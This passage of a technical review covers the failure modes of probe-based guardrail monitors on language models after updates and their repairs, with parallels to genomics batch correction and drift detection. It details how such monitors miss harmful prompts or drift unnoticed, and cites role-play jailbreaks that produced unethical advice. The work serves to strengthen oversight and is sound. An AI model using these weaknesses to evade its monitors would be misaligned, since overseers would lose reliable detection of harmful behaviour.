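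Duan used a lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 70%. But recovery was often nearly complete. The personal-information probes returned to an AUROC of 85% to 86%, compared with 85.5% before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt, the map made the probes worse. This is good evidence that the map had captured the model's change.

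### Nearly the same AUROC, fifteen times the false alarms

Duan's results are about ranking, while Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how probes perform at the old threshold. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

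The alarm rates often changed far more. These were the two extremes:

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to instruction-following model | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% | 91.7% to 91.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell to about one-eighteenth | 74% to 37% | 97.8% to 97.3% |

On 10,000 harmless prompts, the first update would raise false alarms from about 100 to about 1,500. The second would make the alerts look better because false alarms would almost disappear, but the probe would miss nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts.

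False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by half or more only after the second Mistral update. Eight of the ten were among the first nine tests, which mostly followed a base model (one trained only to continue text) as it became an instruction-following model. The other nine mostly followed later updates to instruction-following models. The two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim do not conclude that later updates are safer. They assume that the deployer leaves the probe and threshold unchanged, but do not claim that any company does so.

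Shire and Kim then fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, and safety training disturbed the probes much more than general instruction training did. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target with one set of safety data and 1.6 times with general instructions. In the layer they had selected for monitoring, safety training moved the average activations of harmless prompts by 51 standard deviations in total but by about 2 along the direction the probe measures. That smaller shift was still enough to raise the share of harmful prompts flagged by 27 percentage points. Shire and Kim interpret the shift as harmless prompts moving towards the probe's harmful side, which is plausible, but they ran each kind of training only once.

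Most of the change in the false-positive rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. To predict the change, Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of the 63 tests planned in advance. This fell to 77% among the 22 tests where the rate had moved most.

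A deployer can therefore check an updated model by rerunning the harmless prompts that set the threshold and estimating the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Across 156 tests at different layers, this check flagged 92% of cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on two of Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of these large changes. A general test for any difference between the old and new scores flagged 97% of them, but also flagged nearly half of the other cases.

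### Realignment and the tail of the scores

Shire and Kim also tried realignment with two kinds of map. Ridge regression predicts each old activation from the new ones, while a Procrustes map can only shift, rotate or reflect the new activations. They tested each map 27 times, on their two groups of public updates and their own fine-tuned models. AUROC stayed high throughout, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with the Procrustes map.

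A strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, so a small leftover error can change the false-positive rate substantially. In the example with a threshold of 2.33, a map that leaves every score 0.2 too high raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.7%, and a map that shrinks every score by 10% lowers it to 0.5%. Neither error changes the ranking of the scores, so AUROC would not reveal them. Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions, but Shire and Kim did not correctly predict how much each map would change the spread of the scores, so the exact source of the errors is unclear.

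The two studies are compatible because Duan repaired probes whose ranking had deteriorated, and none of Shire and Kim's probes had that problem. Duan's LoRA updates lowered AUROC by a median of 3.7 points, compared with about 0.9 points in Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models, and nobody has explained the difference. A team that uses realignment should still measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

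### Restandardising on live traffic

Since the update mostly changes means and spreads, an obvious remedy is to replace $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ in the probe with values from the updated model. This is called restandardisation and applies the idea of AdaBN to the probe's inputs. It needs no labels if the new values come from ordinary user traffic.

Shire and Kim tested matching on traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful. The false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target, and in eight of nine tests it was higher than without matching. This happened because half of the prompts used to fit the probe had been harmful, so the original $\mu_j$ lay midway between typical harmless and harmful activations, while the new $\mu_j$ lay close to the harmless ones.

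The error can be large even if the model has not changed. Suppose a probe uses a single activation that averages 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

1. In the half-harmful fitting data, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The raw value that 1% of harmless prompts reach is 2.33, which standardises to $(2.33 - 1)/1.41 = 0.94$. The engineer freezes the threshold there.
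2. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 1.02.
3. With these new values, a standardised score of 0.94 corresponds to a raw value of only $0.02 + 0.94 \times 1.02 = 0.98$.
4. About 16% of harmless prompts reach 0.98, so the probe raises 16 times as many false alarms as intended.

When Shire and Kim instead ran the original half-harmful fitting prompts through the updated model, restandardisation worked much better, with false-positive rates of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. The difference is another case of the prevalence problem described earlier, but here matching creates false alarms. If traffic had a higher share of harmful prompts than the fitting data, matching would cause harmful prompts to be missed.

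### Carrying the threshold over by rank

Another repair moves the threshold instead of changing the probe's inputs. The engineer records how high $T$ ranks among the scores of 1,000 traffic prompts before the update, then puts the new threshold at the same rank afterward. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer. It worked well when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, with false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

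Matching deployment data to training statistics failed when the share of harmful prompts rose. When 5% of prompts were harmful, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them, and when 25% were harmful, it caught only 4% to 7%.

Like the quantile matching described earlier, this method fixes the share of inputs flagged, which limits how many harmful prompts the probe can catch. Suppose that a probe flags 1% of harmless prompts and 70% of harmful ones. In 10,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, it flags 99 harmless prompts and 70 harmful ones, 169 in total. Carrying the threshold over by rank keeps the total at 169:

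| Harmful prompts among 10,000 | Alarms with an accurate fixed threshold | Alarms with a fixed share | Most harmful prompts a fixed share could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 169 | 169 | 100% |
| 500 | 445 | 169 | 34% |
| 2,500 | 1,825 | 169 | 7% |

The last column shows the results if every harmful prompt scored higher than every harmless one. Even with this perfect ranking, the monitor would miss two-thirds of harmful prompts when they make up 5% of traffic and 93% when they make up 25%. The measured results are close to these limits, which suggests that flagging a fixed share of prompts caused most of the failure.

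### Re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts

The most reliable of these repairs uses the stored harmless prompts again. The engineer runs them through the updated model and chooses a new threshold that 1% of them reach. The probe stays the same, and the repair needs no new labels. In the nine tests of this repair, the average false-positive rate was between 0.98% and 1.02% of harmless prompts, against a target of 1%. The calculation doesn't use user traffic, so a surge in harmful prompts cannot raise the threshold.

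Those figures are averages over many random splits of the prompts, and a single threshold reset is less exact. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) shows that if the threshold is the $r$-th highest of $m$ harmless scores, the chance that a new harmless prompt scores above it follows a $\text{Beta}(r,\, m-r+1)$ distribution, or a lower one if scores can tie. For $r = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the mean is 1% and the standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points. With 5,000 prompts and $r = 50$, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points.

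The formula assumes that new harmless prompts come from the same population as the stored ones, but harmless prompts that sound dangerous can behave differently. After Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary test prompts rose by 17%, but it flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe questions written to sound unsafe. Resetting the threshold using the ordinary prompts would correct the smaller increase but leave much of the larger one.

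Re-setting restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the first Mistral example, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the re-set, far below the 79% it caught with 15 times as many false alarms. In most of the other tests, detection stayed close to its old level or improved. As with any fixed reference, re-setting is unsafe if outsiders can tamper with the stored prompts.

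### Paired and unpaired matching

These repairs differ mainly in whether they compare the two models on the same prompts. Let $\bar{s}(U, M)$ be the average score when users $U$ send prompts to model $M$. Comparing last month's traffic on the old model with this month's traffic on the new one gives

$$\bar{s}(U_2, M_2) - \bar{s}(U_1, M_1) = \underbrace{\bar{s}(U_1, M_2) - \bar{s}(U_1, M_1)}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{\bar{s}(U_2, M_2) - \bar{s}(U_1, M_2)}_{\text{change in the users}}.$$

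Unpaired matching removes the whole difference, including the part that comes from users. If more users make harmful requests, it removes the resulting rise in scores as if it were a fault in the probe. Paired matching runs the same prompts through both models, so it measures and corrects only the difference caused by the update. The monitor can then still detect the change in users.

Developers of language models can avoid the confounded design of the X-ray example because they can easily run last month's prompts through a new model. A hospital usually can't scan last month's patients again on a new machine.

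Pairing also explains why rank transfer worked in one test and failed in another. In the first, the same 1,000 traffic prompts went through both models, so the share of harmful requests could not change. In the second, the prompts after the update came from traffic where that share was higher. Restandardising on traffic was also unpaired, because it compared the old model's activations on the fitting prompts with the new model's activations on different prompts.

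Without a paired reference, even a rise in alarms is ambiguous. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the probe flags

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

In the example above, alarms rise from 169 to 445 per 10,000 prompts when harmful prompts go from 1% to 5%. They would rise by the same amount if prevalence stayed at 1% and an update raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.8%. Running the stored harmless prompts through the new model would distinguish these cases, because the probe would flag about 1% of them in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

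Pairing isolates the model's change but does not guarantee an accurate correction. Paired realignment still often missed the target false-positive rate. Its results also cover only the range of prompts that the engineer runs through both models.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, build the pairing into the probe. They run several hundred fixed prompts, called anchors, through each model. The probe's inputs are the angles between a new prompt's activations and those of each anchor, so a change that shifts both in the same way can partly cancel out. These probes lost less AUROC than standard probes after model updates, and they also worked on different models. On average, they preserved at least 85% of the original AUROC's margin above chance. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,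 average AUROC fell from 89% to 73% on a different model. These results also mostly measure ranking, so a deployer would still need to check the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

Paired matching also doesn't correct for traffic changes that make the probe less accurate. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do poorly on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long document. If 20 tokens score 10 and the other 1,980 score 0, the average is only 0.1. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging. Adjusting the mean and spread of the scores afterward would not recover a passage that averaging had hidden.

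### Clamping activations to their usual range

Developers can also change the model's activations to keep them within a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations that roughly measures how much a model is behaving like its usual helpful assistant rather than another character. When they asked a model to play a character and then made a harmful request, lower readings from the first answer correlated moderately with a higher rate of harmful responses to the second request (0.39 to 0.52).

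Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for this reading. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the direction, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

If the reading $\langle h, v\rangle$ is at least $\tau$, the model's activations don't change. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the reading to $\tau$. With $\tau = 2$, readings of 1 and −3 both become 2, so a monitor that takes the reading after this step cannot distinguish slight drift from severe drift.

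Lu and colleagues set the minimum, $\tau$, at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, which was close to the average for the usual assistant. They applied the cap in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get a model to break its rules, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and $\tau$ by comparing results on the same evaluations, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

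In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. Without the cap, the reading started far below the assistant's usual range and the model gave unethical advice. With the cap, the reading did not drop at the start. The model still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

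## Fixed references and unmatched copies of the data

Stored harmless prompts are a useful reference after a language-model update because the prompts have not changed. Laboratories similarly include a material of constant composition in every batch. If the material's readings change, the processing must have caused the change, so researchers can subtract it from the readings of their other samples.

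This solves the problem of the confounded design, where all the patients were in one batch and all the controls in the other. The observed difference there was $\beta + \gamma$, the effect of the disease plus the effect of the batch. A reference sample measured in both batches differs only by $\gamma$, and

$$(\beta + \gamma) - \gamma = \beta.$$

The calculation is correct only if processing affects the reference and the other samples equally.

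### Spike-in controls

A spike-in is a known amount of synthetic RNA that a laboratory adds to each sample. Suppose two samples contain the same number of cells, but the cells in the second hold twice as much RNA, as in the c-Myc case. The sequencing machine produces 100,000 reads from each:

| | Reads from cells | Reads from spike-ins | Cell reads per spike-in read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 |
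| Sample 2 | 94,737 | 5,263 | 18 |

The totals are equal, but the last column shows the doubling.

*20 years of stemness* describes a case in which spike-ins reversed a conclusion. Chd1 is a protein that promotes gene activity in embryonic stem cells. Standard analyses of mouse cells without Chd1 found essentially no genes with reduced activity, even though the cells renewed themselves less well. When researchers used equal numbers of cells and added spike-ins, they found lower activity across thousands of genes. Other evidence supports this result. The cells contained less RNA in total, and mouse embryos without Chd1 stop developing just after implantation, when they would normally grow very fast.

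Critics of spike-ins object that technicians may not add exactly the same amount each time, and that synthetic RNA may not behave like a cell's own RNA. Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017) tested both objections in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing*. They put one mouse cell in each well of a 96-well plate, broke the cells open and added two sets of spike-ins. They added the sets separately in two-thirds of the wells and premixed in the rest.

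For each well, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' read counts. Anything that affects both sets equally, such as a well that yields few reads, cancels out of this ratio. Pipetting errors can change the ratio only when the sets go in separately, so the variance due to pipetting is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{vol}} = \frac{\text{variance with separate addition} - \text{variance with the mixture}}{2}.$$

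The division by two accounts for the two separate additions. The difference between the two variances was not statistically significant on any of the four plates. The variance with the mixture gives an upper limit on how much the two sets varied in behaviour, and it corresponds to an error of about 8% in the scaling factor. The scaling factors varied by at least 30% between wells, so the correction was much larger than its likely error. When Lun and colleagues added this amount of error to real datasets, fewer than 5% of the genes identified as differing between groups changed.

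A difference in how efficiently the machine detects spike-ins and cell RNA causes errors only if it varies from well to well. If the machine detects spike-ins twice as efficiently in every well, the factor of two cancels when researchers compare wells. However, the experiment compared two synthetic sets with each other, and cell RNA may vary more. The technicians also added the spike-ins after breaking the cells open, so researchers could not use them to tell whether some cells had released less of their RNA.

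Other laboratories may also be less precise. Athanasiadou and colleagues added spike-ins to six samples of the same RNA and needed correction factors between 0.74 and 1.14 to make the results agree. They tentatively attributed the differences to errors in diluting and pipetting the spike-ins. An error of about 25% could hide a moderate change in total RNA, so a laboratory should measure its own error before relying on the method.

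Spike-ins usually provide one scaling factor per sample, so they cannot correct a batch effect that raises one gene's readings and lowers another's. Lun and colleagues explicitly excluded that task from their study.

### Negative-control genes

A negative-control gene is one whose activity researchers expect to stay about the same in all their samples. A family of methods called RUV (removing unwanted variation) uses such genes to estimate each sample's exposure to processing effects. *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor of interest are observed* gives the underlying model, which for one gene in one sample is

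$$y = x\beta + w\alpha + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ describes the biology of interest, and $\beta$ is its effect on the gene. $w$ is the sample's exposure to unwanted variation, $\alpha$ is the gene's sensitivity to that variation, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A negative-control gene has $\beta = 0$, so its readings depend only on $w\alpha$ and noise.

Control genes alone are not enough in a fully confounded design. They can show that the patients' batch had a high $w$, but not how strongly $w$ affects a gene that the disease may also affect. RUV-III, one version of the method, gets this information from technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same sample. Suppose a laboratory runs one sample on two days:

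1. On the second day, the control gene reads 1 unit higher and gene G reads 3 units higher. The biology is the same, so G is three times as sensitive to the unwanted variation.
2. In a patient's sample, the control gene reads 2 units above normal and G reads 10 units above normal.
3. The unwanted variation accounts for $2 \times 3 = 6$ units of the rise in G. The remaining 4 units may be due to the disease.

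This works even if the laboratory processed all its patients on one day. But if the disease itself raises the control gene by 1 unit, the method subtracts 3 units too many from G. The real method uses many control genes, which reduces noise but does not help if the disease affects most of them.

The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* recommends keeping a control gene if using it improves the results by various measures. This is reasonable for studying known biology, but those measures may not reveal the loss of a cell state that nobody has described. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* recommends also choosing some positive controls, genes that should differ between the groups, to help judge the results.

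Spike-ins can also serve as negative controls, but they may not be enough by themselves. In *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data*, RUV methods performed worst when they used only spiked-in microbes as controls and best when they also used apparently stable microbes from the samples themselves.

Many existing datasets have no suitable replicates. For these, *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* (Molania, Foroutan and colleagues, 2022) proposes averaging small groups of samples that share the same known biology and processing, then treating averages with the same biology but different processing as replicates. In a test on 176 rectal-cancer measurements made on 14 plates over four years, the method separated four known cancer subtypes more clearly than the standard normalisations did, and its results depended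 less on the number of reads per sample.

The method also preserved variation in the share of cancer cells in each tumour, which the researchers had chosen not to remove. But researchers must know the main biological groups in advance to use it. If one plate contains an unrecognised subtype, the averages will differ for a biological reason, and the method will treat that difference as unwanted.

### The same reference sample in every batch

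The Quartet project, which supplies reference materials to laboratories, offers a simpler method. A laboratory measures the same reference sample in every batch and divides each gene's reading in the other samples by that gene's reading in the reference sample.

In this example, all the patients are in batch 1 and all the controls are in batch 2. For both genes, the true amounts are 30 in patients, 20 in controls and 10 in the reference, so patients have 1.5 times as much as controls. Batch 1 multiplies the measured amount of gene A by 4 and of gene B by 1, while batch 2 multiplies gene A by 2 and gene B by 3.

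| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, batch 1 | 120 | 30 |
| Reference, batch 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Controls, batch 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Reference, batch 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Patients ÷ controls, raw readings | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Patients ÷ reference | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Controls ÷ reference | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Patients ÷ controls, using the ratios | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the raw readings, gene A appears to triple in patients and gene B appears to halve. The ratios give the right answer for both because each gene has its own reference reading. Centring each batch would have removed the difference between patients and controls entirely.

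Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with six others in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies…* (2023). They used cells grown from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. One twin's cells served as the reference, and the task was to distinguish the other three people using measurements of RNA, proteins and small molecules. For each kind of measurement, they used data from 15 batches. In the balanced design, every batch contained all three people. In the confounded design, each person's samples came from five batches that contained neither of the other two.

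| Method | Balanced design | Confounded design |
|---|---|---|
| Centring each batch; ComBat | Grouped samples by person perfectly | Grouped samples no better than chance |
| Harmony | Little improvement | Predicted age and sex no better than uncorrected data |
| SVA, which estimates hidden sources of variation | Worked well | Worked well on most tests |
| RUVs, which learns from replicates of the reference | Worked well | Worked well on most tests |
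| Ratio to the reference | Worked well | Worked well; best overall |

SVA's success shows that a shared reference is not always necessary. However, SVA keeps the differences that researchers name in advance and may remove others, so Yu and colleagues advise against it when a study might contain unknown subgroups. For the same reason, it would be a poor choice for finding a new disease.

The test conditions favoured the ratio method. The reference came from the identical twin of one of the three people, and all four supplied the same type of cell. Age and sex are also easy to predict from such data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio method, like the others, got worse under strong confounding in an earlier study with simulated data. They suggest that the simulation's assumptions explain the disagreement.

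Errors in the reference affect every sample in its batch, so the researchers recommend including two or three copies of it per batch. Using three in a batch of 96 adds about 3% to the cost. The method still works with moderate errors. When the researchers added noise with three times the usual standard deviation to the RNA reference, the ratios still separated people much better than the uncorrected data did.

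Dividing by a reference works only if the batch multiplies the readings without adding to them. Suppose batch 1 also adds a background of 10 to gene A. The patients' readings would then be 130 and the reference's 50, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 3. With two references containing different known amounts, the laboratory could estimate both the multiplier and the background.

A gene that is inactive in the reference causes a different problem, because its reference reading, which is the divisor, is close to zero. *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* suggests adding a small number to make the division possible, but the result then depends on the number chosen. A gene that is active only in a new disease is likely to have this problem.

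All such results are relative to the reference. Quinn, Erb and colleagues (2019) point out in *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* that analysts who do not choose a reference still use one implicitly. For example, scaling every sample to the same total expresses each gene relative to all the others. An explicit reference is better for safety because a laboratory can check whether it has stayed constant.

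### Control samples that define the batch effect

CellANOVA, a method for single-cell data published in *Nature Biotechnology*, uses whole control samples, such as cells from healthy people, as its reference. It treats differences between control samples from different batches as batch effects, finds the main directions of these differences, and removes them from all samples, including those from patients. Patient samples are not used to find these directions.

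This protects much of the disease signal but not necessarily all of it. Suppose the controls vary between batches only along the first of two measurements, and a disease moves cells by $(3, 4)$. Removing variation along that measurement leaves $(0, 4)$, so the size of the disease effect falls from 5 to 4. If the disease moved cells by $(3, 0)$, its effect would disappear. Healthy people also differ biologically, and CellANOVA may treat some of those differences as batch effects.

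Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Condition‐Associated Pattern Extraction and Recovery…*, make the same criticism, warning that CellANOVA can remove real signal because it requires biological and technical effects to be at right angles. In their simulations, their own method, CAPER, had the highest combined score for removing batch effects and preserving biology at all three noise levels. CellANOVA came fairly close when the biological signal was weak but broke up groups of similar cells when the signal was strong. Because the developers of a competing method designed these simulations, the results are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how much it matters in practice.

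### Reference inputs for a deployed model

As in these laboratory methods, operators of deployed models could pass a fixed set of inputs through the new equipment and learn the correction only from those inputs. This is an extrapolation, since the genomics studies above did not test deployed classifiers.

A hospital could scan a test object with a dark area and a bright one. Suppose the areas measure 50 and 150 on the old X-ray scanner and 70 and 190 on the new one. The new scanner therefore multiplies the old scanner's brightness values by 1.2 and adds 10. Patients' images averaged 100 on the old scanner. This week they average 136 on the new one, which corresponds to $(136 - 10)/1.2 = 105$ on the old scale.

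The scanner accounts for most of the rise, but the remaining 5 units may come from a change in the patients. Matching this week's average to the training average would have removed those 5 units too. For MRI, volunteers scanned on both machines could replace the test object, like the volunteer who was scanned at 116 sites.

An engineer could correct normalisation layers in the same way. AdaBN could calculate its means and spreads from reference images taken with both the old and new equipment, then correct for the difference between the two sets of values without using any live images. An unusual batch of patients would then have no effect on the correction.

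The reference has to pass through every stage that the real inputs pass through. Spike-ins added after technicians break cells open cannot reveal a problem with how the cells were broken open. A test card close to a car's camera could reveal a dirty lens but not fog further down the road. A scanner may affect lung tissue differently from a plastic test object, so the hospital should check the correction on some real patients, ideally ones whose conditions doctors have already confirmed.

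A reference cannot correct for a nuisance shift that comes from the users. Suppose users of a language model adopt new slang in the same month that more of them make harmful requests. Both changes can shift a monitor's scores, and the stored prompts will contain neither. Rerunning the stored prompts can rule out a change in the model, but people have to examine some of the new requests to separate the effects of slang from those of harmful intent.

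### A raw copy for the monitor

Engineers can also give the task model matched features, which may improve its accuracy, and give the monitor a copy of the data from before the matching step.

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, tested a closely related design. Their method rescales the final feature vector $h$ of every image to the same length:

$$h' = \frac{h}{\tau\,\|h\|}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, every vector has length 10. The network trains on these vectors and uses them to classify images. But the method uses $h/\tau$, which keeps the differences in length, to decide whether an image belongs to an unknown class.

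After training on CIFAR-10, the average length of $h$ was 0.90 for known images and 0.15 for unknown ones. In an ordinary network, the averages were 6.16 and 5.43, so length was a much weaker cue. A made-up example with ten classes shows how much can depend on which copy the monitor reads. Suppose that, per unit of length, the top class's logit leads each of the other nine by 0.6 for a known image and by 0.4 for an unknown one:

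| Image | Confidence from rescaled features | Confidence from raw features |
|---|---|---|
| Known, raw length 0.90 | 98% | 96% |
| Unknown, raw length 0.15 | 86% | 17% |

Regmi and colleagues measured the effect by setting the threshold to accept 95% of known images and counting how many unknown ones it also accepted. Lower is better:

| Training | Features used by the monitor | Unknown images accepted |
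|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw | 53.4% |
| With rescaling | Rescaled | 48.7% |
| With rescaling | Raw | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the monitor the raw features. Classification accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network. The results were worse on CIFAR-100, where the method still accepted 65% of unknown images, averaged over three network designs, compared with 79% after ordinary training.

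These 2023 results are on small images and involve no new cameras or other equipment changes. The method also rescales each image separately instead of matching a batch to training statistics. The results clearly show that a transformation can be harmless for classification but harmful for monitoring, but running a monitor on the raw data alongside batch matching is still an inference from them. The later findings on Tent and ROSETTA also suggest that length is a useful cue.

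The main cost of a raw monitor is that it also reacts to nuisance shifts. In the earlier worked example, known inputs had an average score of 0, unknown inputs had an average of 4, and the alarm threshold was 3. Suppose a new scanner adds 2 to every score, and 1,000 of the next 10,000 inputs are unknown:

| Scores used by the monitor | False alarms | Unknown inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | About 1,430 | 999 of 1,000 |
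| Matched to the training mean and spread | 0 | 139 of 1,000 |
| Corrected using reference inputs | 12 | 841 of 1,000 |

Staff would have trouble finding the 999 cases among more than 2,400 alarms. The corrected monitor is the best of the three, but its results in the table depend on the hospital knowing the scanner's effect exactly. If the hospital estimated the effect by comparing 25 reference cases on the new scanner with the training average, the typical error would be 0.2. With an error of that size, the monitor would catch about 790 to 880 unknown inputs and raise about 6 to 23 false alarms. Measuring the same cases on both scanners would usually reduce the error.

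A hospital without a suitable reference could still use the raw monitor to detect changes in the whole batch and a matched monitor to choose individual cases for review. It would then get one warning about the batch instead of 2,400 separate alarms. The matched monitor would miss many unknown inputs, so staff would also need to review a random sample after a warning.

### The size of the correction as a signal

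A matching step already calculates how far the batch differs from training, so logging that difference takes almost no extra work. For instance, the source of a batch could be identified almost perfectly from the statistics that AdaBN replaces. The idea that the log could serve as an alarm is again an inference from such results.

Engineers can use the log to detect changes that don't appear in individual matched scores. When every input in the worked example was unknown, the monitor flagged only 0.1% of them after matching, but the log would have recorded a shift of 4 in the average. Even if only 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, the average moves by 0.04, about four times its standard error. Real batches also vary for harmless reasons, so engineers should compare each correction with those from ordinary weeks. If they check repeatedly, they need a suitable sequential test.

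The size of the correction does not reveal its cause, but reference inputs can help:

| Week | Logged change in the average score | Change for reference inputs | Change left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10% unknown inputs only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

After matching, the average score would be 0 in all three weeks.

The log is most useful when the correction is simple, such as shifting and rescaling the data, because more flexible methods can make large corrections when there is little to correct, as ComBat did.

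Opposite changes can also cancel out. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.4 in the same week that unknown inputs raise the average by 0.4, the logged change in the average is zero. Engineers should also log the spread, which would still rise from 1 to 1.56. The reference inputs would show the scanner's change of −0.4.

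## Deciding when to adapt, abstain or raise an alarm

A logged correction can look normal or unusual depending on what engineers compare it with. If they compare each week's correction with the previous week's, a slow change can continue indefinitely without producing a large difference.

### How a moving baseline absorbs slow change

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a week's average score is more than 0.5 above a baseline. The baseline starts at the training average of 0. At the end of each week, the engineer moves it halfway towards that week's average, so that it keeps up with harmless changes. Now let the average score rise by 0.2 a week:

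| Week | Average score | Moving baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.60 | 0.40 |

The alarm never goes off, even though by week 20 the average score matches that of a batch of only unknown inputs in the earlier worked example. With a baseline fixed at 0, the alarm would have gone off in week 3.

If the baseline moves a fraction $a$ of the way toward the scores each week and the scores rise by $d$ a week, the gap between them approaches $d/a$. Here, the monitor misses any steady rise of less than 0.25 a week. A sudden jump of 4 would set off the alarm, but the gap would halve every week, so the alarm would stop after three weeks even if the scores stayed high.

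*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes comparing each window of data with either a moving reference, which is the window just before it, or a fixed reference, which is data from before any drift. With a fixed reference, a harmless change, such as a new scanner, keeps the alarm on until someone updates the reference. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows are better at detecting sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

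A model that adapts continuously is a moving baseline, because each update makes recent data look more normal. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models that forecast 96 time steps ahead, with an adapter that corrected the forecasts as real outcomes arrived. The adapter absorbed a lasting change in the data within 96 steps, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. A monitor that tracks only the adapted model's errors therefore has little time to detect such a change. With realistic feedback, the adapted model also forecast worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

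### Evidence that accumulates

Even with a fixed reference, repeated checks produce false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Sequential testing keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however often staff check the results.

One tool for this is the test martingale, which works like the wealth of a bettor in a fair game. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets that the data have departed from the reference. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a simple bet. For each new input, let $u$ be the share of reference scores at or below its score. The wealth $S$ then changes as follows:

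$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}}\,\big(1 + \epsilon\,(u - 0.5)\big).$$

The bettor must choose $\epsilon$, between −2 and 2, before seeing $u$. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5 and no choice of $\epsilon$ increases the bettor's wealth on average. If scores have risen, a positive $\epsilon$ does.

The chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%. If more than 1 in 100 bettors could reach 100 and stop there, the average wealth of all bettors would exceed the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. For a false-alarm chance of at most 5%, the threshold is 20.

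Small changes can add up to strong evidence. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 and every input has a $u$ of 0.55. None of these inputs looks unusual, but each multiplies the wealth by 1.05, so it passes 100 after 95 inputs. Real scores vary, so detection would more likely take a few hundred inputs.

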